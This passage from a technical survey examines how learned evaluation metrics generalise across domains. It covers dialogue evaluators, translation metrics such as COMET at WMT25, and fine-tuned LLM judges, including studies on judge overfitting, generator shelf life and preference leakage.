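Comparing two metrics on the same test set is more informative than comparing one metric on two test sets, because a hard set lowers both metrics' scores. MaUdE scores higher than BERT-RUBER by 0.079 on PersonaChat and 0.042 on ConvAI2. It scores lower by 0.298 on TopicalChat, 0.170 on GRADE's DailyDialog set, 0.156 on EmpatheticDialogues and 0.009 on Twitter. These differences support the domain explanation, although the two metrics also use different negative examples, and BERT-RUBER uses a reference.

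GRADE and USR give weaker evidence that the training domain limits an evaluator. GRADE does better on all three DailyDialog sets and USR does better on TopicalChat, as expected from their training data. But on one of the DailyDialog sets, PredictiveEngage's, GRADE leads by only 0.018, and USR leads if Spearman correlation is used instead.

The same method removes the apparent advantage of Deep AM-FM, a metric trained on Twitter. Yeh and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.326 on Twitter data as evidence that training in the target domain helps. But BERTScore, which compares a response with the reference and was not trained on dialogue, reaches 0.369 on the same data. Deep AM-FM scores lower than BERTScore on Twitter and higher on PersonaChat, the opposite of what training on Twitter should produce.

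A cleaner experiment keeps the metric fixed and changes only its training corpus. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz did this with a BERT model trained to tell a real next utterance from a random one. These are its Spearman correlations with human ratings of relevance:

| Training data | Film dialogue | TopicalChat | DailyDialog | Chats with Meena, Mitsuku and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue, 3,750 conversations | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
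| TopicalChat, 3,750 conversations | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| TopicalChat, full training set | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Training on the matching corpus helps by 0.03 to 0.07, but the differences between columns are much larger. At least for this metric and these two corpora, the choice of test set matters far more than the choice of training corpus. All three versions do best on DailyDialog, which none of them had seen in this training. Training on the full TopicalChat training set is no better than training on a small part of it.

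MaUdE's relative loss outside PersonaChat is several times larger than any effect in this experiment, so its training corpus may explain only part of its failure. The rest could come from its design or the kinds of negative examples it learned from.

### Evaluators and generators that share a corpus

Matching the evaluator's training data to the test domain is also risky, because the generator may have been trained on the same data. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz give the extreme example of a chatbot that only repeats responses from its training corpus and a metric that only accepts responses from that corpus. The chatbot would get perfect scores without being any good at conversation.

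A milder version seems quite possible. People wrote the TopicalChat conversations with reading material to draw on, so many of the replies contain interesting facts. A generator trained on the corpus may learn to insert facts whether or not they fit. An evaluator trained on the same corpus may learn that replies containing facts are usually real, and score them highly. Because both models would have learned the same feature of the corpus, the evaluator would be least able to detect the generator's most typical fault, which is inserting facts that don't fit.

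Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz raise this concern but do not test it. They suggest training the metric on separate data, which is practical only if the metric needs little data, or on a different domain. Splitting one corpus in half, as Ghazarian and colleagues did with DailyDialog, prevents the two models from memorising the same sentences, but both halves still share the corpus's patterns. Separate corpora don't fully solve the problem if both models start from the same pretrained model. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz advise against using their own BERT-based metric for final evaluations, since it might favour chatbots built on BERT or a similar model.

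### COMET on biomedical translations

Research on translation has tested the effect of domain with better controls. COMET, a widely used metric, turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors with a pretrained language model, XLM-RoBERTa. A small network then predicts a human score from these vectors. Most human scores available for training come from earlier editions of WMT, which tends to reuse domains such as news from year to year. In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics task described metrics of this kind as robust to different domains, but had mostly tested them on domains similar to the training data.

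For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 judgements of biomedical translations in 11 translation directions. The translations came from 21 participants in a WMT task on abstracts of medical papers. Linguists with experience of medical texts marked the type and severity of each error using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, and the errors determined the score. Professional translators also wrote new references, because some of the existing ones might have been written by non-native speakers or machines.

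Zouhar and colleagues measured how much each metric gains over a baseline in each domain. The baseline is the average of three surface metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER, which compare words or characters with the reference. Comparing COMET's correlations in the two domains directly would be misleading, because the datasets differ in ways that affect any metric's correlation. In the biomedical data, 72% of the segments have no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data, but a segment with errors loses 7.6 points on average, compared with 4.1.

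This design assumes that surface metrics work equally well in every domain, so that any change in their correlation comes from the test data. It also assumes that Kendall correlation rises linearly with a metric's true performance, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same in both domains and subtraction makes sense.

The table gives segment-level Kendall correlations, with gains calculated from the published figures.

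| Metric | Further training on human scores | WMT | Biomedical | Gain on WMT | Gain on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface average | No | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | No | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism, with source | No | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
| COMET-DA (2021) | Overall ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
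| COMET-MQM (2021) | Overall ratings, then MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| UniTE | Yes | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

The metrics trained on human scores lose at least 30% of their advantage on biomedical text, and BLEURT loses all of it. BERTScore and Prism also use pretrained models but are not trained on human scores, and they keep most of their advantage or increase it. GEMBA, which prompts a general language model for a score, drops from a gain of 0.138 to a loss of 0.009. The model is closed, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on WMT data.

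The baseline is less steady across domains than the first assumption requires. From WMT to biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rises from 0.134 to 0.213 and chrF's from 0.151 to 0.192, but TER's falls from 0.140 to 0.100. With TER alone as the baseline, COMET-DA's gain would rise slightly, from 0.169 to 0.184, while COMET-MQM's would still fall, from 0.188 to 0.149. The size of the domain effect therefore depends a good deal on the baseline. The raw correlations support its direction, since every metric trained on human scores correlates less well on biomedical text and the three pretrained metrics without such training all correlate better.

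### Where COMET's weakness comes from

COMET might start out as a decent judge of biomedical text and lose this ability as fine-tuning adapts it to WMT. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by retraining it for different lengths of time, with up to eight passes over the overall ratings and up to eight over the MQM scores.

After one pass over the overall ratings, COMET's correlation was 0.324 on WMT and 0.282 on biomedical text. After eight further passes over the MQM scores, the correlations were nearly unchanged, at 0.323 and 0.270. The correlation was lower on biomedical text at every stage, so COMET had not learned the domain and then forgotten it.

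The gap between the two domains existed before any training on human scores, when the final network was still random and the correlations were 0.118 and 0.071. These figures may mean little, since a metric hardly works in that state. Still, the raw gap doesn't by itself show that training on WMT caused it.

Another possibility was that XLM-RoBERTa had been trained on too little medical text. Zouhar and colleagues trained it further on biomedical text and then rebuilt two metrics on it. This improved BERTScore but not COMET. Since both metrics use the same pretrained model, they concluded that COMET's weakness comes from its training on human scores.

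A much better base model may still help. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a trained metric from Google that replaced the older mT5 model with Gemma 3. The new metric scored single translations significantly better than its predecessor. The improvement was by far the largest for Japanese to Chinese, which the developers attribute to Gemma 3 being better at one or both languages. They also made other changes, such as telling the model which kind of human score to predict, so the improvement may not all come from Gemma 3. Switching to a newer, stronger model is also a bigger change than giving the old one more medical text.

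Training on human scores from the new domain helped most. COMET's correlation on biomedical text rose from 0.287 with no biomedical judgements to 0.313 with 1,000 and 0.328 with 6,000, so the first thousand brought nearly two thirds of the gain. The improvement also shows that COMET's design can work on biomedical text. However, the extra judgements came from the same pool of annotators as the test data and covered the same translation systems. Some of the improvement may come from learning those annotators' habits and those systems' typical errors, and might not carry over to other medical translations.

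COMET is still useful on biomedical text. COMET-DA had the highest correlation of any metric, 0.284, just ahead of Prism at 0.267. Someone who needed a metric for medical abstracts and had no ratings could reasonably have chosen COMET-DA. Choosing by WMT results would have led them to COMET-MQM, which was the best metric on WMT but did worse than COMET-DA on biomedical text.

Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain because annotation was expensive, and they scored single sentences without the surrounding text. They also left out system-level comparisons because the biomedical task had too few systems.

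### New languages and harder texts at WMT25

WMT's 2025 evaluation task changed much more than the domain. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test covering 16 language pairs, many of them new to the task, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. An automatic tool selected passages likely to be hard to translate, and segments were often as long as a paragraph.

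The next table gives average results for the 14 language pairs with references. The score for single translations is pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, and the score for systems is soft pairwise accuracy.

| Metric | Type | Sees a reference | Single translations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | Yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
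| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on human scores | Yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, sees only the translation | No | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained on human scores | No | 0.484 | 0.526 |

Metrics with no training on human scores ranked highest on single translations, ahead of trained metrics that had beaten them in recent years. By the logic of Zouhar and colleagues, COMET-22's gain over surface metrics had become negative. COMET-22 trailed chrF by only 0.015 on single translations, but by 0.080 on whole systems.

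COMETKiwi-22 takes the source text as input, yet it scored slightly below Sentinel-cand, which does not. Whatever COMETKiwi-22 had learned about comparing a translation with its source helped little on this test.

Lavie and colleagues call the success of the simple metrics surprising and do not claim to have explained it. They list the difficult texts, the longer and therefore fewer segments, and the wider range of languages and translation quality as possible causes. They ruled out the use of soft pairwise accuracy as the cause, since ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same scores. Part of the system-level gap arises because some translation systems are optimised directly for trained metrics. On a selection of systems meant to reduce this problem, COMET-22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.789.

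References seem to explain a good part of the rest. A professional translator has already dealt with the unusual vocabulary, so a metric that only compares texts needs much less knowledge of the domain or the language. One participating team submitted TASER, a metric that uses OpenAI's o3 model, in versions with and without a reference. The reference raised its score for single translations from 0.499 to 0.549, a larger difference than that between COMET-22 and any of the surface metrics. GPT-4.1 had no reference, so its low score of 0.489 can't be compared fairly with chrF's.

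Some developers have since given up on trained metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a translation model, says that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation but that strong general models do, citing the WMT25 results and Cohere's own tests. The WMT25 results support this for ranking translation systems, but are much less clear for single translations. On single translations, Claude 4 scored only 0.352 with the organisers' simple prompt, while GEMBA-v2, which prompts the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a more developed method, reached 0.533 without a reference.

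Figures from the later WMT26 task aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which presents a family of translation models and a rubric-based language-model judge for them, reports that the official measure for single translations is now Pairwise Difference Pearson and that the main results cover eight priority translation directions. A trained metric's results could therefore rise or fall between the two years without any change in how well it handles new languages.

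A metric may also rank translations correctly within each language and still give misleading averages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that the metrics score equally good translations differently depending on the language. This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, people give system A 90 points in German and 70 in Bhojpuri, and system B 80 and 75, so A is better on average, by 80 to 77.5. A metric gives A 0.86 in German and 0.60 in Bhojpuri, and B 0.84 and 0.65. It ranks the systems correctly in both languages, but B gets the higher average, by 0.745 to 0.73, because the metric spreads scores more widely in Bhojpuri than in German. *XQ-MEval* proposes aligning the score distributions across languages before averaging.

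### Training across several domains

Collecting human ratings in every domain is expensive, so Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021), in *MDD-Eval*, tried to transfer what a dialogue evaluator learns from one domain to others. They trained a *teacher* model on DailyDialog++ to classify responses as relevant, adversarial or random. They also generated many more responses to conversations from four corpora (DailyDialog, ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and TopicalChat). Some were real replies that they corrupted, back-translated, or partly masked and refilled, and others came from chatbots or were utterances drawn at random.

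The teacher labelled all these pairs, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those where its confidence was at least 70%. This left about 2.6 million pairs, of which they used 600,000 to train a *student*. The student had to predict the teacher's labels, fill in masked words, and give similar answers when noise altered a response. Filling in masked words teaches it the language of the new corpora. Its score for a response is the probability it assigns to the "relevant" class.

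These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings, with DEB, the best existing metric on average, for comparison:

| Test set | One of the four corpora | DEB | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Yes | 0.486 | 0.501 | 0.579 |
| PersonaChat | Yes, as ConvAI2 | 0.579 | 0.528 | 0.621 |
| TopicalChat | Yes | 0.116 | 0.218 | 0.520 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Yes | 0.395 | 0.345 | 0.374 |
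| Film dialogue | No | 0.649 | 0.383 | 0.537 |
| Twitter | No | 0.214 | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| Average | – | 0.407 | 0.371 | 0.476 |

The improvement on TopicalChat is the most impressive, since no person had rated or labelled any TopicalChat response for this training. Training on the teacher's labels alone raised the correlation from 0.218 to 0.373. Adding the word-filling task raised it to 0.484, and adding the training with noise raised it to 0.520. So about half of the gain came from the labels, and most of the rest came from the word-filling task, which adapted the evaluator to the language of the corpora.

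Outside the four corpora, the student did much better than its teacher on film dialogue, though still well below DEB, and slightly worse than its teacher on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding film and Twitter data to the training set. That would probably help in those two domains, but it wouldn't make the evaluator reliable in domains it hasn't seen. They also chose test sets on which most leading metrics already did fairly well, so their averages are likely to be higher than a user would get on an arbitrary new domain.

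Pooling the corpora without a teacher is evidently not enough if the labels still only separate real replies from constructed negatives. When Zhang and colleagues retrained three older metrics on all four corpora together, the average correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.317 for USR and from 0.394 to 0.379 for GRADE, and rose from 0.347 to 0.369 for USL-H. USR's correlation on TopicalChat, its original training corpus, dropped from 0.423 to 0.159.

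The student learns from the teacher's labels, so it also inherits any shortcut the teacher learned from DailyDialog++. Filtering by confidence removes doubtful labels, but some high-confidence labels can still be wrong. In one example from the paper, the student gives a high score to "I don't know", a response that human raters found inappropriate in that context.

### Improvements without data from the new domain

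Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Correlation and Robustness*, improved results in many domains while training only on DailyDialog. They argued that the usual training data contain very good and very poor responses but little in between, so they replaced 20% of the training examples with middling ones. To make a middling negative, they swapped the real reply for an earlier utterance from the same conversation, which stays on topic but doesn't answer. To make a middling positive, they kept the last two turns and shuffled the earlier ones. They labelled each one with a blend of 80% of the original label (0 or 1) and 20% of the evaluator's current score. They also changed the loss so that scores spread more evenly between 0 and 1.

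The change raised the average Spearman correlation over 17 test sets from 0.323 to 0.415, and the correlation rose on every set. Evidently, the earlier low correlations outside DailyDialog were largely due to a weakness in the training method that hurt the evaluator everywhere, rather than to the domain.

Giving an evaluator fewer parameters to fit also makes it less dependent on its training corpus. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz's metric, the small regression whose only negative example is "i don't know", has almost identical correlations whether it is trained on film dialogue or TopicalChat. Those correlations range from 0.15 to 0.58 depending on the test set, so a metric can be insensitive to its training corpus and still be unreliable.

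Combining metrics is simpler still. Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores of all the metrics they tested, and the average matched or beat the best single metric on four of the six datasets with references. On TopicalChat, for example, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.459, against 0.412 for USR. Metrics trained on different corpora probably have different errors, which partly cancel out in the average. The average did badly on GRADE's DailyDialog set, where its correlation was 0.163, against 0.337 for DEB, because most of the metrics did poorly there and pulled the average down.

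None of these methods can predict which metric will work in a new domain. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz recommend collecting some human ratings in that domain to choose between metrics, which takes far fewer ratings than training one. With 200 rated responses, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07. That is small enough to distinguish USR's correlation of 0.582 on PredictiveEngage's DailyDialog set from its 0.057 on GRADE's, but too large to choose between two metrics with correlations of 0.35 and 0.40.

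## Fine-tuned language-model judges: format, generator and question

A general language model can evaluate text when prompted to rate a response or pick the better of two. Developers who want something cheaper or easier to reproduce often fine-tune a smaller open model on example judgements. These fine-tuned judges can usually explain their verdicts, which older metrics cannot do, but they can still overfit. They may do well only in the format they were trained on, on responses from familiar generators, or on questions they have already seen.

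### How developers make a judge

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a fine-tuned judge. Developers collect questions, have several models answer them, and get verdicts on the responses from people or from a stronger model such as GPT-4. They then choose a format, either *pointwise*, where the judge scores one response at a time, or *pairwise*, where it picks the better of two. Finally, they train the judge on these examples, for which there are three main methods.

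In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model is trained only on correct judgements, which it learns to reproduce word for word. The loss is −log P(j|x), where x is the question with its responses and j is a correct judgement.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses a correct judgement j⁺ and a wrong one j⁻ for the same x, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log P(j⁺|x)/P₀(j⁺|x) − log P(j⁻|x)/P₀(j⁻|x) ] )

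where P₀ is the model before this stage and β a constant. The loss falls when training makes the correct judgement more likely relative to the wrong one than it was at the start. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, use SFT first, to teach the form of a judgement, and then DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently.

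In *reinforcement learning*, the judge writes several judgements of the same pair of responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a reward given only when the judge picks the right response in both orders of the pair, which discourages it from favouring whichever response comes first.

Negative examples therefore include both poor responses and wrong judgements. A program can check the verdict against the label but can't check the explanation in the same way, so a judgement with the right verdict for a bad reason still counts as correct.

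The poor responses raise the same problems as in dialogue metrics. For maths questions, Whitehouse and colleagues used responses with a wrong final answer. For open questions, they had a model alter the question and answer the altered version, and they labelled that answer as the worse one. Unlike random negatives, these answers stay close to the topic, but some may still suit the original question. To guard against shortcuts, Yu and colleagues made good and poor responses equally likely to be the longer one, and in their maths data they made good responses equally likely to come from either of two sources.

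### Four early judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran four early judges, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's tests. These models are long outdated, but few later studies have made this comparison so fully. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on three pairwise tests and the Pearson correlation with the labels on Prometheus's pointwise test.

| Judge | Format learned | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
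|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Pairwise | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | Pairwise | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | Both | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | Pointwise | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each response separately | Pointwise | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | No judge training | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

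Prometheus had a correlation of 0.864 on its own test but chose correctly only 24.58% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Its accuracy rose to 54.24% when it graded each response separately and Huang and colleagues compared the grades. The questions, responses and labels were the same, so the format alone accounted for about 30 points. The remaining gap to JudgeLM's 82.39% could come from factors such as unfamiliar questions, different standards or ties between grades.

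Judges trained to compare pairs transferred much better to each other's pairwise tests. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM came within a point of it. New questions and responses often reduced these judges' performance far less than a new format reduced Prometheus's.

GPT-4 labeled both the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so a high score on either means agreement with GPT-4. But the version of GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues ran agreed less with the Prometheus test's labels (0.742) than the Prometheus model did (0.864). The model had apparently learned patterns specific to those labels as well as GPT-4's general standards.

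Some dependence on format is normal even without judge training. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B, prompted but not trained as a judge, gave scores that conflicted with its own comparisons for 23.32% of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time when answers differed clearly in quality, but only 42% when they were close in quality. So a gap between formats doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning caused it.

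The early judges' responses to new instructions are better evidence. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their usual output. Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well with their original, general prompts as with prompts that named a specific aspect to judge, such as factuality or toxicity, so they were probably ignoring the new prompts. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.39% to 68.57%, but this is weaker evidence, because examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.78% to 64.86%.

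The early judges also relied on surface quality. The LLMBar benchmark includes pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong but looks better, for instance by being more fluent or longer. On one set of such pairs, called Neighbor, the four judges chose correctly only 16.5% to 23.1% of the time, while GPT-4 reached 64.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges tended to prefer the wrong response. Huang and colleagues didn't run the untuned models on these pairs, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning created this preference or small models of the time already had it.

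### Are such judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted to its training data. As evidence, they trained three new models on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes its verdict, the same model with an output that only picks a class or a score, and DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, the three models scored 82.44%, 82.16% and 81.30% respectively, compared with 82.39% for JudgeLM. Results on the PandaLM and Prometheus tests were similarly close. DeBERTa fell far behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of its texts exceed the 512 tokens DeBERTa can read.

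Equal scores on an in-domain test show that the test doesn't require a large model's wider abilities, but the model may still have them.

On Prometheus's test, the three new models' scores correlated with one another at 0.954 to 0.977 but with the labels at only 0.826 to 0.846, so they evidently made mostly the same errors. This could mean that the training data determined their judgements almost completely, or that part of each label is noise that no model could predict. Their correlation with GPT-4 was only about 0.63, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to this dataset.

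LLMBar also supports the inference. DeBERTa beat all four judges on every set of misleading pairs despite being smaller, but it scored only 26.9% on Neighbor.

"Classifier" is a fair description of judges that can't change their output or apply a new criterion. Even if these judges overfitted to their data, they still learned something general. Auto-J, for example, reached 77.79% on JudgeLM's test, ahead of GPT-3.5's 72.57%.

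As a remedy, Huang and colleagues pass uncertain cases to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the judge's output minus the entropy of the same model's output before fine-tuning. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. When GPT-4 judged the least certain half of the cases, JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would give about 74.3%, so the measure finds many of the cases that the judge gets wrong. The measure is unlikely to help when a judge relies confidently on a shortcut.

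### Old and new generators

The cross-tests changed format, questions, generators and labels at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated two of these influences in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They treated a judge's input as a question drawn from one distribution and two responses drawn from another, so they could change either distribution while keeping the other fixed.

Each generator answered every question in two datasets 20 times, and the share of correct answers (pass@1) measured its strength. The datasets, both with known answers, were DeepScaleR, which contains olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On DeepScaleR the generators fell into two clear groups. The weak ones, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, scored 0.17 to 0.26, and the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.42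 to 0.50. The weak group stands for the models available when developers train a judge, and the strong group for models released later.

Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model writes better answers. No judge was trained on responses from its own base model, and the weak and strong sets cover the same questions. Singh and colleagues trained three models on example judgements written by GPT-4o, using SFT, DPO or both. They count a judgement as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

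Let A(train, test) be the accuracy of a judge trained on one group's responses and tested on another's. The main measures are:

- FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)
- BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)
- QuestionGen = accuracy on new questions − accuracy on questions from training, with new responses in both cases

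Here are the accuracies on new DeepScaleR questions, in per cent, for judges trained by SFT and DPO together:

| Model | Responses judged | Untrained | Trained on weak | Trained on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 27.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 29.1 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8 | 71.4 | 68.5 |
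| Mistral-24B | Strong | 38.0 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

FutureProof was negative in all nine DeepScaleR settings (three models and three training methods). Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that judges generalise poorly to newer models. But FutureProof compares one judge on two different test sets, so it can't separate two possible causes. The judge may be unfamiliar with the strong models' responses, or those responses may be harder for any judge, since a capable model's mistakes are often subtler.

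The untrained models help to separate these causes because they have no judge training to go out of date. They also did worse on the strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. They lost 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges lost 0.9 points and the untrained models lost 1.4. The negative FutureProof values could therefore come entirely from harder items. The results for summary checkers on newer summarisers are ambiguous in the same way, because ChatGPT's accuracy fell there too.

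RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem by keeping the test fixed and changing only the training data. It was also positive in all nine settings, so judging strong responses did benefit from training on them. The gain was 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 2,500 pairs. It was 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO, alone or combined with SFT. (The paper's text credits the gain of 7.6 points to Mistral-24B with DPO, but according to its detailed results it belongs to Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO. Mistral-24B gained 4.4 with DPO.)

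This gain could also arise because strong responses are better training material in general, in which case judges trained on them should also do better on weak responses. On DeepScaleR, these judges gained an average of 4.1 points on strong responses (RefreshAdvantage) but lost an average of 1.1 on weak ones (BackCompatibility). Training on the same kind of generator as in the test therefore added about 2.6 points, the average of 4.1 and 1.1. On MMLU-Pro, judges trained on strong responses gained 2.7 points on strong responses and 0.7 on weak ones, so strong responses were better training material there, and matching the generator added only about 1 point.

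These effects are much smaller than the benefit of training a judge at all. The Mistral-24B judge trained on weak responses reached 65.2% accuracy on strong ones, 6 points below the retrained judge but 27 points above the untrained model.

### Questions seen in training

New questions affected accuracy more than new generators did. The judges were less accurate on questions absent from training in 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR, by 4.9 points on average, and in all 12 on MMLU-Pro. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained with SFT and DPO on strong responses. The untrained models did nearly as well on the new questions as on the old ones, with an average difference of 0.3 points, so the new questions were not noticeably harder.

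A likely reason is that the judges memorised answers. In this test, familiar questions come with new responses but keep the same correct answers, so a judge that has learned that the answer is 42 can look for 42 without following the reasoning. Such memorisation would be ordinary overfitting at the level of the question. It would also explain why DPO, which produced more accurate judges than SFT in most cases, usually led to larger drops.

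Splitting the pairs at random into training and test data would hide this effect, because the same question could occur in both. Developers need to set aside whole questions for testing. The new questions in this study still came from the same two datasets, so the results don't show how a judge trained on olympiad problems would handle, say, questions about physics or law.

### Retraining and continual training

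Training a new judge from scratch whenever better generators appear is expensive. Singh and colleagues therefore tried *continual training*, in which a judge that has already learned from weak responses trains a little longer on strong ones. They did this only with DPO on DeepScaleR, with one extra pass over the strong responses. These are the accuracies on strong responses to new questions, in per cent:

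| Model | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

After continual training, the Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind those retrained from scratch, and Ministral-8B had not improved at all. These figures don't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that, for these two models, continual training removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continual training, since the judges retrained from scratch were trained for three passes over the strong responses.

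Ministral-8B also shows that FutureProof can be a misleading target. Its FutureProof value improved from −1.6 to −0.4 because its accuracy on weak responses fell from 56.4% to 55.3%, while its accuracy on strong responses did not change.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also favour a generator because the two are related. Many developers train new models on text written by a leading model, then use the same model or a relative of it as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting bias *preference leakage* in their paper of the same name. The judges in their experiments were prompted general models that had not been fine-tuned for judging. The student models they judged had been trained on a judge's output.

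GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these student models in pairs, using the teacher models that wrote their training answers as judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

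Averaged over two benchmarks, the score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. If the bias were symmetrical, 23.6% would mean that a student won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other model did. The scores for Llama and Gemini were 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. Those for GPT-4o and Llama were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so the bias is not universal. Every large score involves Gemini, perhaps because its style differs more from the other two models' styles than theirs do from each other.

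The bias shrank as the judges became less closely related to the teachers. For Mistral students, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from the same family but a different series. It also depended on how the students learned, and was 5.2% for students that received only preference labels from the teachers, through DPO.

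Part of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small BERT classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of three students had written an answer. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the meaning, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

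The score has no outside standard, so it can't show which of two disagreeing judges is wrong. Li and colleagues used human labels as that standard. They took comparisons that included an answer from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, but paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it (18.7). Removing style may therefore help less in practice than the rewriting experiment suggests.

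Preference leakage is a particular worry for fine-tuned judges because many are trained on verdicts by GPT-4 or a similar model. They could inherit that model's preferences and favour generators trained on its output. Li and colleagues include this relationship in their definition, but their experiments on inheritance test the reverse case, in which the model that writes the training data descends from the judge.

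### Judges trained since 2025

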